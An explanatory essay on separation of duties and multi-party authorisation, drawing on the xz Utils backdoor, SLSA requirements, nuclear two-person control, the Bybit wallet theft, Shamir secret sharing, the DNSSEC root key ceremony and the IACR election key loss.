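One maintainer of xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, held nearly all of these duties. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools largely alone for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Jia Tan did useful work and gradually became a second maintainer, then published two releases containing a backdoor in February and March 2024. On affected machines, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were using more processor time than they should. He announced it on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

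Most of the backdoor's code was in the project's public repository, inside files that looked like damaged compressed data for testing the tools. The script that extracted the code and put it into the program was only in the release archives, which Linux distributors download and build from. Release archives often contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one was not obviously suspicious.

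| Duty | What Jia Tan did | How a separate person or system might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | Prepared test files with hidden code | Not applicable |
| Review and accept it | Added the files to the repository | A reviewer could have asked how the author made the files and which test used them |
| Build the release | Added the extraction script to the archive | An automated build from the repository would have left the script out |
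| Publish the release | Signed and uploaded the archive | A publisher could have compared the archive with the repository |

A separate builder would probably have helped most, because the hidden code did nothing without the script. Jia Tan could still have put the script in the repository, but a reviewer could have read it there. Review alone seems weaker, because the test files were supposed to contain meaningless data and a reviewer who trusted a colleague of two years might easily have accepted them.

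Jia Tan's identity is still unknown. In 2022 several accounts with little other history pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer, and many investigators suspect that the same attacker controlled them. The formal condition is defined in terms of users, but the system can only check accounts. An attacker who persuades a project to trust two accounts can write a change with one and approve it with the other, and the condition for k = 2 will appear to hold.

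Many open-source projects also have only one or two active maintainers, which limits how far they can divide duties. Automating the build is therefore the easiest improvement for a small project, because it separates one important duty without needing another volunteer.

### What SLSA requires

SLSA (2025) announced the current version of the standard, 1.2, in November 2025. This version added four levels of requirements for writing, reviewing and managing source code. The top level requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of development that the project has placed under these rules. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

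SLSA's *Source* requirements call for either the uploader and reviewer of a change to be two different trusted persons, or two trusted persons to review a change that someone else uploaded. An outsider can therefore contribute code with approval from two trusted persons, while a trusted uploader needs approval from one other trusted person.

The approval has to cover the final version. If the author changes anything during the review, that change needs review too, since otherwise an author could get approval for harmless code and then add the harmful part. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, although SLSA allows an exception for routine automatic merges. The system must also show reviewers clearly what the change would do, which for plain text means a line-by-line comparison. For other files, SLSA only recommends a form that a human can understand, and it's hard to see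 what that could be for a deliberately damaged test file like the ones in xz.

Organisations may permanently exempt from review a "trusted robot", such as a tool that updates the outside components a program uses. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation whose identity and code nobody can influence alone. Without that limit, someone who could edit the robot alone could use it to skip the review.

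If xz Utils had met the top level, Collin or another trusted person would have had to agree to the test files. But the requirement applies to the repository, so it would not have covered the script in the archive. SLSA's separate requirements for builds have the build system produce a signed record of the source and process behind a package, which could have revealed that the archive didn't come from the repository alone. SLSA acknowledges that it does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and an attacker who takes over enough roles in a small project comes close to being such an organisation.

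### Using a privilege and granting it

Li and colleagues assumed that holding one permission never implies holding another. That assumption is reasonable for the permissions to write and release code, but false for the permission to edit roles, because its holder can grant any of the others. If Ana could also edit roles, she could release a change alone, but her row in the table of privileges would stay the same and the team would still pass the test for k = 2.

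The check should therefore count every privilege that a user could obtain without anyone else's help. By that count, Ana already holds every privilege the change requires, so the team fails the check. Removing her release privilege again wouldn't help, because she could grant it back to herself. The team has to take away her power to grant it, or take away her other duties and leave her only the job of granting privileges.

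In the Clark-Wilson model, only the person who certifies a program may change the list of people who can use it, and that person may not run it. This stops administrators from directly using the privileges they hand out, but not from giving them to an accomplice or to an invented employee whose password they know. An organisation can make invented employees harder to create by having one department open accounts and another assign roles to them.

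Changing the rules that enforce separation of duties can defeat it just as well as changing people's roles. SLSA lists what different insiders can do to a source repository. Contributors can propose changes, while maintainers can also add contributors, alter their permissions and modify the controls that enforce review. A maintainer acting alone could turn off the review requirement, merge a bad change and turn the requirement back on. The hosting system's administrators can bypass the maintainer's controls, change how the system behaves and access its secret keys. Someone with enough access may simply bypass a review, as xAI said had happened in 2025 with a change to its chatbot's instructions.

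This raises the old question of who guards the guardians. If a security team controls Ana's privileges, someone has to control the security team's. If a supervisor does that, someone has to control the supervisor's privileges too, and there is always a last person or group whom nobody else controls.

One partial answer is to protect the rules in the same way as the code. If two people must approve a change to the code, two people must also approve any change to the review requirement, the list of approvers, or this requirement itself. No maintainer can then weaken the rules alone, and the project doesn't need a higher level of maintainers. SLSA's suggested questions for judging a hosting system include how it stops a single maintainer from tampering with the project's controls. SLSA also recommends that an administrator need at least one other trusted person to erase anything from a project's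 history, but only for ordinary code changes does its top level require a second person. This seems backwards, because erasing history can destroy the evidence of other changes.

A rule that protects itself still depends on the software that enforces it. Someone who controls the server can edit the stored rules directly or replace the program that reads them. The rule's owners can also get locked out if too many approvers leave, and someone has to appoint the first approvers without approval.

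If the server immediately copies each log entry to a separate machine run by different people, an administrator who switches off review can stop future entries but can't remove the one that records the switch. SLSA has a similar idea called continuity. A project that claims to enforce a control must be able to show that the control was on without a break, and any change made while it was off restarts the period of continuous enforcement. Users of the software can then see the gap, but only afterwards and only if somebody looks.

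A project can also give the top level of access to an outsider. If a hosting company keeps the project's code, the project's maintainers can't alter the company's servers or logs. The company's administrators can, so SLSA suggests asking roughly how many of them have that access and whether they need a second person's approval to use it. The project still has to trust those administrators, but a dishonest maintainer would need help from one of them to alter the servers or logs.

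## Multi-party authorisation: how an approval is made binding

Multi-party authorisation requires at least one other authorised party, the approver, to agree to an operation before it runs. When the rule calls for two parties, it is also called dual authorisation or two-person control. It suits operations that cannot sensibly be split into separate jobs, such as deleting a database or sending a missile alert.

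An approval is binding if the system will not act without it and it covers exactly what the system then does. A colleague's "looks fine" in a chat window meets neither condition, because an engineer can run the command without asking, or run a different command after getting the approval.

### From gold safes to missile crews

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes two-person control in use a century before the Cold War, the period to which people often trace it. In 1855 a railway company sent gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. The company meant to keep the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. But a railway employee gave a thief a wax impression of one key, and the thief made his own impression of the other, which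 was in an unlocked cupboard at Folkestone.

Pedersen gives two versions of who held the keys. In the first, the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone. In the second, an agent in each town and the ship's captain all had both keys. If the second version is correct, any one of them could have opened the safes alone, even though the safes needed two keys.

In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies to open and close their vaults in the presence of two people, and never to keep a key to a box they had rented out. Pedersen thinks the committee worried mainly about liability. A customer might claim that the staff had emptied a box, and the company had a good defence if its staff couldn't open the box alone. By 1914 one company was telling the courts that its boxes opened only when the customer's key or combination was used together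 with the company's.

In 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on locks for the American nuclear weapons that NATO allies operated. His science adviser wrote in an attached paper that one purpose of the locks was to guard against "an individual psychotic". For some locks, two people each set half of the code. Submarines still had no such locks in 1987 and relied on the number of people a launch involved. The whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived, two teams of officers verified it, and crew members with no part in the launch sequence handed over the keys.

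The US Air Force has areas, called no-lone zones, that nobody may enter alone. Since at least 1993 it has required each person there to know the task and be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unauthorised act. Pedersen found no such requirement in a 1979 navy report that listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material. The requirement matters because someone who can't tell sabotage from maintenance can watch sabotage happen without recognising it.

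Two-person control has never done much to stop an attacker who can coerce everyone it depends on. In 2004 a gang stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by threatening the families of two officials who both had keys to the vault. One defence is to keep the second person out of reach. Pedersen describes a routine for opening a credit union in which one employee goes in first while another watches from outside, on the phone. A robber waiting inside can threaten the first employee, but the vault won't open without the second, who can call the police.

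### The president's order

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Officers check codes to confirm that the order comes from the president, but the law doesn't require the defence secretary, a general or Congress to agree with it. Two-person control begins with the crews who carry out the order. It stops a launch officer from firing a missile alone, but doesn't protect against a president who is mistaken, ill or reckless.

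In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. His question had no good answer, because the codes authenticate the person who gave the order but not that person's judgement. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but this is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a second person's consent, because the crew would have to recognise the order as illegal with little information and very little time.

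The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, and the president may have only minutes to decide. A second person might be unreachable or already dead. This argument is serious for a response to an attack under way, but much weaker for a first strike, when there may be days to consult somebody. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a first strike.

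Ordinary organisations have the same gap if staff only check that an instruction came from the chief executive. If two finance officers must both release a large payment but only confirm who ordered it, the chief executive can still move the money alone. Approval binds the person at the top only if the approver is free to judge the order itself and cannot be replaced by that person for refusing.

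### Seven steps from request to deletion

Suppose an engineer, Dana, wants to delete an old customer database, orders-2019, and the company requires a colleague to approve the deletion. A sound approval procedure has seven steps, and leaving out any of them makes it possible to bypass the procedure.

1. Dana makes a request that names the operation, the database and any options, and the system gives it a unique number. If Dana could ask for permission to "clean up old databases", the approver, Eli, would be agreeing to an intention, and Dana could decide later which databases it covered.

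2. The system shows Eli the exact operation, using the same data that it will later execute and a display that Dana can't alter. Without this step, Dana could describe one deletion and submit another. An attacker who controlled the display could do the same to both of them. A name can also mislead an honest requester, so it helps to show the size of the database and when anyone last used it. If somebody was using orders-2019 this morning, Eli should ask why.

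3. The system checks that Eli may approve this kind of operation and that he isn't Dana. Otherwise Dana could approve the request herself, or ask a new colleague who has no idea what the database is for. The check has to compare people as well as accounts, because Dana may have a second account for administrative work.

4. Eli signs the request. His device computes a hash of it and combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature, and the check fails if even one character of the request has changed. Without a signature over the operation, the system knows only that Eli said yes to something, and Dana could change the name of the database after he had agreed. If the request runs a script, the hash must cover the script's contents. A hash of its file name would let Dana edit the script after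 the approval.

5. The database server verifies the signature itself before it deletes anything. Many companies could easily get this wrong by putting the check in the website where people file requests. Anyone who could log in to the server directly would then bypass the whole procedure.

6. The server marks the request number as used and refuses it from then on. Otherwise somebody could submit the same approval again. If the team later restored orders-2019 for an audit, the old approval would delete it a second time. An approval that nobody uses should also expire.

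7. The system records the request, the approval and the result in a log that neither Dana nor Eli can alter. Barrett and colleagues count help with later investigations among the benefits of multi-party authorisation, on condition that the record is permanent and tamper-resistant. Without it, Eli could deny having approved the deletion, and he would have less reason to be careful.

Steps 3 to 6 come down to a test that the server can run by itself. Let m be the full operation, n the request number, r the requester, a the approver, E the set of people who may approve m, and s the signature. The server runs m only if

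a ∈ E, a ≠ r, n is unused, and Verify(pkₐ, H(m, n), s) = true

Here pkₐ is the approver's public key and H is the hash function. With more than one approver, the server repeats the test for each and checks that they are all different people. If the keys are safe and the software is correct, a request that passes has the approver's signature on exactly the operation that runs. The test can't show whether Eli understood what he was signing, which depends on the display in step 2 and on whether he paid attention.

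A different design makes it harder for the second person to agree without thinking. Pedersen describes ISE-T, short for "I See Everything Twice", an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change to copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to plant any backdoor they liked, no two users built the same one, so the system detected them all. Colluding administrators could agree on a backdoor beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about collusion. The design also doubles the work, which is probably acceptable for a few critical changes a month but not for routine ones.

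The approver also has to be able to refuse, and Barrett and colleagues warn that the system has little value otherwise. They note that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having somebody independent audit a share of all approvals. Both checks happen after the operation, so they catch an abuse of seniority but don't prevent it.

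### Dual authorisation in NIST's catalogue and in the cloud

NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, Special Publication 800-53, has two controls that closely match this procedure. AC-3(2) requires the system to enforce dual authorisation for privileged commands or other actions the organisation selects. CM-5(4) requires dual authorisation for changes to selected system components and system-level information. Under CM-5(4), both people should have the skills to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. This is similar to the Air Force's rule for no-lone zones.

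For both controls, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. Dana can't arrange a favour from Eli in advance if she doesn't know who will review her request. The bankers in Nash and Poland's description of a payment device rotated the duty every morning. Rotation works well with a large pool of approvers. But in a team where only two people understand the database, it would replace a competent approver with one who can't judge the request.

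Under AC-3(2), organisations should also consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. An operator at a chemical plant who sees a tank overheating shouldn't have to find a colleague before shutting a valve. Often a company can require two people for only one direction of a change. For example, switching off an automatic shutdown could need two people, while triggering it needs one. This doesn't work where both directions are dangerous, as with issuing or cancelling a missile alert.

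Ordinary companies can use both controls from NIST's catalogue, but neither is in NIST's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation has to decide to add them.

Cloud providers now sell ready-made versions. Microsoft's documentation for Azure Backup describes "multi-user authorization", which protects stored backups from the administrator who manages them. A security administrator owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. The backup administrator needs permission on both the backups and the Resource Guard to perform dangerous operations, such as switching off the feature that keeps deleted backups recoverable. They normally have to request the Resource Guard permission, which an approver can grant for a limited time. Azure checks both permissions when the operation runs. Microsoft warns that the backup administrator must not hold standing permissions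 on the Resource Guard, since they could then perform these operations without approval.

This is strong on step 5, because the service that holds the backups does the checking. It is weaker on steps 4 and 6, because the approver grants access to a set of protected operations for a period, and a backup administrator who asked to change one setting could use that access to make a more damaging change. Amazon's multi-party approval is narrower, because a team of approvers votes on a single request, such as sharing a protected backup vault with a new account. A company might need to do this if attackers had locked it out of its old account.

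### A second person and a second device

Approving a narrow operation is generally a stronger control than approving broad access. Eli can judge whether the company still needs orders-2019. But if Dana asks him for access to the production servers for the afternoon, he has to predict everything she might do there, and everything a thief might do through her open session. Barrett and colleagues say that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the request is for a small, well-defined function. They still see a use for broad approvals in unusual repairs, where nobody has written a specific operation in advance. As a compromise, the engineer can work through a closely monitored machine while a colleague approves each command.

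Google found a weakness in multi-party authorisation: in a large company, the requester and the approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer. An attacker who can break into one of these computers can probably break into others, then file a request from one and approve it from another. Narrower requests don't fix this. Security engineers would call it a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

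One old remedy is to give everyone a second computer used only for sensitive work. Barrett and colleagues found this expensive and hard to sustain, because people end up wanting the same features on both. Google instead asks the requester to confirm very risky operations on a phone with tight security restrictions. The server that receives the request acts only after a separate service has shown the operation to the requester on the phone and returned a signed confirmation. Google calls this three-factor authorisation. It doesn't stop a dishonest employee, because the person who makes the request is also the one who confirms it.

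| Threat | Approval by a second person | Confirmation by the requester on a secure phone |
|---|---|---|
| One dishonest employee | Protects | Doesn't protect |
| An attacker who controls one workstation | Protects | Protects |
| An attacker who controls most workstations | Doesn't protect | Protects |
| Two employees who collude | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

Barrett and colleagues recommend combining the two, with the requester confirming on the phone and a second person approving through a simple web page. Together they cover every row except collusion, as long as people read what they approve. The phones also have to be independent in practice. If one administrator account can install software on every phone and workstation, an attacker who steals that account can bypass both checks.

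### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, without stealing any approver's key. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, a store of currency that automated systems online aren't supposed to be able to access. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum network that acted only when three of six authorised people signed, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe, and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and never reveal it.

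The attackers first compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked temporary credentials for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login, according to Safe's statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. They then changed the code of the live website. Bybit required three people to move its money, but one developer's credentials were apparently enough to change the page all three relied on.

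Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered page did. It worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer started to sign, the page saved a copy of the real transaction, substituted the attackers' transaction and sent that to the hardware wallet. Once the signer had approved it, the page showed the real transaction again and kept the signature for the attackers' transaction.

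| | What the website showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A routine transfer out of the cold wallet | Replacement of the wallet's own program |
| Destination | Bybit's intended address | A contract that the attackers controlled |
| Amount | The sum that Bybit meant to move | Zero |
| Type of operation | Ordinary call (type 0) | Delegatecall (type 1) |

A delegatecall lets another program's code run as if it were part of the wallet, with the power to change the wallet's stored data. That data included the address of the program that contained the wallet's rules, such as the requirement for three signatures. The attackers' code had a function named "transfer" which, instead of transferring anything, replaced that address with the address of their own program, which accepted instructions only from them. By Curvegrid's count, they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, which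 is less than three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace.

Up to that point, the wallet's program had worked correctly. It verified three genuine signatures over the exact operation it carried out, which satisfied steps 4 and 5. Step 2 failed because the signers had read a description of a different operation.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a livestream two hours later that the website had displayed the correct address and data, and that he hadn't checked the data on his hardware wallet. It is less certain what the signers' devices displayed. Rivas and colleagues recreated both transactions on common wallets and found them easy to confuse, since the important part was a long string of characters unreadable to a person. The clearest sign was the operation type, which was 1 (a delegatecall) instead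 of 0. Even that might not have worried a careful signer, because Bybit had sent a legitimate delegatecall in January. Curvegrid notes that the basic models of one popular hardware wallet couldn't decode these transactions at all.

An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that the signers "blindly signed". That is true, but it puts too much blame on them, because signers can check little when a device shows them an unreadable string.

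Requiring more signatures, even six out of six, would not have helped if the extra signers had used the same website, because they would have seen the same false page. Extra approvers add protection only to the extent that their checks are independent.

Before the Bybit attack, North Korean hackers had used a similar method to take $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, by compromising the laptops of several developers. The Block reported that the developers' screens showed a familiar Safe page while their hardware wallets signed something else. At Bybit, the hackers could reach every signer through one website instead of having to get into the signers' own machines.

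#### A check outside the website

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* proposed a check that could have exposed the difference. A signer computes the hash of the intended transaction on a separate computer, then compares it character by character with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. The routine transfer and the replacement of the program would have had completely different hashes, so a signer could have spotted the mismatch without understanding the data.

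The separate computer has to get the transaction from a trustworthy source. If it downloaded the attackers' version from Safe's server, the hashes would match, and the signer could catch the attack only by noticing the delegatecall. It is safer to enter the intended address and amount by hand from Bybit's own records. This resembles ISE-T, in which two people or machines separately produce the same operation and the system compares the results.

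An interim report by the investigators Sygnia traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Trail of Bits had earlier assumed that the attackers compromised the signers' own devices, and acknowledged that parts of its analysis were extrapolation. Bybit announced that two outside firms had found no sign of a compromise in its infrastructure. Bybit had an obvious interest in that finding, but Safe's statement is consistent with it. The hash check would have been useful whether the attackers compromised the signers' devices or the developer's machine.

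Safe's server also accepted a mismatched pair from the altered page: the real transaction and a signature for the false one. Safe has since added an automated check that rejects such pairs, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it works. The check would have stopped this version of the attack, but attackers who control the page could send the server a matching pair and hide the false transaction from view, so the check doesn't replace an independent display.

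In *The Bybit Incident*, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) partly blame the wallet's design, which collects signatures outside the blockchain instead of recording each signer's vote on it. Recorded votes would have left a public proposal that signers could inspect through another website. But a signer who voted on the altered page without checking elsewhere would still have voted for the wrong transaction.

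#### Limits that the wallet could have enforced

Some safeguards don't depend on signers reading requests carefully. Trail of Bits suggested disabling delegatecalls, which would have blocked the Bybit attack, and restricting where the wallet could send funds. Rivas and colleagues similarly argued for least privilege. Bybit mostly needed simple transfers, and a wallet limited to those would have had a much smaller attack surface and shown its signers readable requests.

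They also suggested an internal service to check each transaction against Bybit's policies. The attackers submitted the final transaction themselves, and the wallet accepted it because it accepted valid signatures from any sender. A service that only monitored Bybit's own outgoing traffic would therefore have missed it. The service could have blocked the transaction only if the wallet had required its signature along with the human ones.

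The Wilson Center proposed a delay on large withdrawals to give Bybit time to review them. A delay triggered by the amount would have failed here, because the transaction the signers approved moved no money. By the time the large withdrawals began, the attackers' program controlled the wallet and could bypass any delay in the old program. The delay would have had to apply to changes in the wallet's program as well.

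## Thresholds: how many approvers out of how many

Bybit's wallet required approval from any three of its six signers. This is a threshold, or k-of-n, rule, under which any k of n named parties can authorise an operation and a smaller group can't. The choice of k also determines how many people it takes to block an operation. Under a 3-of-5 rule it takes three, because the remaining two are too few to authorise it. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one person can block every operation by refusing, falling ill or losing a key.

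The simplest way to enforce a threshold is to count valid signatures, as Bybit's wallet did. Counting doesn't work for a secret that is useful by itself, such as the combination to a safe or the key to an encrypted backup, because anyone who has the whole secret can use it without approval. The holders have to divide such a secret among themselves.

### Dividing a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Each group of five needs its own lock that none of them can open but everyone else can, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven.

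Shamir used points on a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of the form

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The secret is a₀, the height of the curve at x = 0. Whoever divides the secret picks the other coefficients at random and gives q(1) to the first holder, q(2) to the second, and so on. Any k holders can together work out the curve and find the secret.

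Suppose the rule is 2-of-5 and the secret is 7. The arithmetic works like a clock with 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12, so 13 becomes 0 and 17 becomes 4. The number of hours must be prime. With a randomly chosen slope of 5, the line is q(x) = 7 + 5x.

| Holder | 7 + 5x | Share, on the 13-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |

If holders 2 and 3 meet, they see that their shares differ by 5, so the slope is 5. Going back two steps from holder 2 gives 4 − 5 − 5 = −6, which is 7 on the clock.

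Holder 1 alone can't learn anything about the secret. It could be 0 with a slope of 12, 1 with a slope of 11, and so on through all 13 possibilities, each equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. Real systems use a very large prime instead of 13, because anyone can try 13 guesses.

The holders can replace all the shares without changing the secret by choosing a new curve that starts from the same a₀. Shares from the old curve don't combine with shares from the new one, so a thief who stole one share last year and another this year can't use them together. Removing one person is harder because, as Shamir pointed out, a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can't access it.

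He also suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one. Under a threshold of three, the president could then act alone. A company may want that, but because a threshold counts shares, the number of people needed to meet it can be smaller.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key, and a device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a signature. Shamir argued that the device needs no protection against inspection, since it stores no secret. But it does need protection against tampering, because a thief who altered it to keep the key after the first cheque would never need the cards again.

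A threshold signature removes this weakness because no device ever reassembles the key. Each holder uses their share to compute a partial signature, and software combines k of these into one ordinary signature. This works because the secret is a fixed combination of the shares. For holders 2 and 3 above, the secret is three times holder 2's share minus twice holder 3's, or 3 × 4 − 2 × 9 = −6, which is 7 on the clock.

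If signing a message meant multiplying it by the key, the signature for the message 5 would be 7 × 5 = 35, or 9 on the clock. Holder 2 could compute 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, which is 8, and holder 3 could compute −2 × 9 × 5 = −90, which is 1. The two results add up to 9, the correct signature, and neither holder has sent the other a share. Multiplication would be insecure, because anyone who saw a holder's result could undo the multiplication and recover the share. Real schemes use operations that are very hard to reverse. In many of them, the holders can also generate their shares together, so the complete key never exists in one place.

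A threshold signature usually looks the same whichever holders took part, so an organisation that wants to know who approved a change needs a separate record. A wallet that counts individual signatures creates this record automatically. Threshold signatures also don't stop holders from signing something they misunderstand.

### How high to set the threshold

A higher threshold makes theft harder and also makes it harder for the rightful holders to act. The trade-off is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that in a given year each of five holders has a 0.02 chance of losing control of their key to an attacker, and that each has a 0.9 chance of being reachable when the organisation needs a decision. If the holders are independent, meaning that what happens to one says nothing about the others, the chance that an event with probability p happens to at least k of n holders is

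P(k, n, p) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that the holders can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.096 | 0.99999 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.0038 | 0.9995 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00008 | 0.991 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0000008 | 0.92 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.000000003 | 0.59 |

Requiring three of five holders to approve, instead of two, makes theft about 50 times less likely, and the holders can still act 99% of the time. If all five had to approve, they would be unable to act about 40% of the time.

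Adding holders can both reduce the risk of theft and make it more likely that enough holders can act. Shamir recommended setting n to 2k − 1, which gives rules such as 3-of-5 and 4-of-7. The secret then stays hidden if thieves steal k − 1 shares and recoverable if the owners lose k − 1. With the same probabilities as before, 4-of-7 has a theft risk of 0.000005 and a 0.997 probability that the holders can act, both better than under 3-of-5. But adding holders without raising k makes theft easier. The risk under 3-of-7 is 0.00026, more than three times the risk under 3-of-5.

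Regularly renewing the shares makes an attacker much less likely to collect enough of them. If the shares stay the same for ten years and nobody notices the thefts, an attacker has a 0.046 chance of collecting three of the five. If the holders replace the shares every year and destroy the old ones, the attacker has to steal three in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.0008.

#### When one event takes every key

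All of these figures assume that holders are independent, but real holders rarely are. They may use the same model of wallet, work in the same office or depend on the same administrator. Bybit's signers, for example, all relied on one website.

Suppose there is also a 0.005 chance of a common-cause failure that gives the attacker every key at once, such as a malicious update to software that all five holders use. If c is that chance and P is the risk from separate thefts, the total risk is

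c + (1 − c)P

The risk under 2-of-5 rises from 0.0038 to 0.0088, and under 3-of-5 from 0.00008 to 0.0051. Requiring a third signature now removes about 42% of the risk, down from 98%. Requiring a fourth or fifth would barely help, because no threshold can bring the total below 0.005. Halving c would bring the 3-of-5 risk down to 0.0026. Once a threshold is reasonably high, an organisation therefore probably gains more from finding out what its holders share than from adding another signature.

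Estimating c is hard because these events are rare and each is different. The 0.02 is doubtful too, because attackers go after careless holders, and an average across all five understates how easy the weakest three are to compromise. The exact risks therefore matter less than the pattern, in which a small shared risk quickly outweighs the separate ones.

Common causes can also make several holders unavailable at once. Five holders who each normally have a 0.9 chance of being reachable are less likely to be reachable on New Year's Day or when they are all on the same flight.

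### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. These signatures form a chain that ends at a single root key. Someone who stole this key and could also intercept people's traffic could pass off false addresses for almost any website as genuine.

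The key sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the body that manages the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must come from organisationally separate parties unaffiliated with ICANN (which oversees the system), PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (which maintains the root zone). This requirement deals directly with common causes, since seven officers from one company would satisfy a plain 3-of-7 rule, but their employer could pressure all of them.

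According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a metal key for a safe-deposit box at the signing site, and the staff use these keys to reach the credentials for signing. The officers don't carry any part of the root key itself, so three stolen metal keys are useless to someone who can't get into the building. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also divides the work among a ceremony administrator, a safe controller, a system administrator and several kinds of witness, which adds separation of duties to the threshold. A different group, the recovery key share holders, keep shares of a key that can restore the backups if the hardware fails.

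The metal keys are a weaker barrier against the people who run the site, who could presumably force the boxes open. That would be difficult to hide, though, because the officers act as witnesses and report to the wider internet community. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page also provides scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies, along with independent audit reports.

Taking part is a lot of work for one signature, but the operator can plan for it because the ceremonies follow a schedule. The 62nd is set for 12 August 2026 and will sign the keys for the last quarter of the year. If each officer independently has a 0.9 chance of attending, the probability that at least three of the seven will come is 0.9998. In April 2020, however, the pandemic kept officers at home all at once. Several sent their metal keys to ICANN and watched the ceremony by video. The root stayed signed, but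 for a time ICANN held keys that the rule normally prevents it from holding.

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the root key. This is only weak evidence that the 3-of-7 rule works, because the building, the hardware and the publicity would also deter a thief.

### The cryptologists' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs several of the main academic conferences on cryptography. In autumn 2025 its members voted online to elect three directors and four officers (announced in IACR 2025). They used Helios, which adds up encrypted ballots without decrypting them. The election's trustees then use their keys to decrypt the total (IACR, *About the Helios System*).

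The IACR election had three trustees, and decrypting the result required all three. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one of them had irretrievably lost a private key, in what it called an honest mistake. The other two had submitted their parts, but nobody could decrypt the result without the third. The association cancelled the election and started a new one with the same candidates and voters, running until 20 December.

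The 3-of-3 rule had a purpose. As IACR explained, it prevented any two trustees from secretly working out the result or reading individual votes. This fits the threat that Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010), in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, had described after a trial of the system. They thought outsiders were unlikely to go to great lengths to attack such a low-stakes election, and worried more about insiders, who had more to gain and might be candidates themselves. (During the trial, the three of them shared the password to the system's only administrator account.)

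The 3-of-3 rule gave too much weight to collusion and too little to lost keys. If each trustee has a 0.02 chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 election fails with probability 0.059 and a 2-of-3 election with probability 0.0012. If each trustee also has a 0.02 chance of being willing to cheat, moving to 2-of-3 raises the probability that enough of them are willing from 0.000008 to 0.0012. That seems a good tradeoff for an association's elections, but it might be a bad one for a national election, where a government could pressure the trustees.

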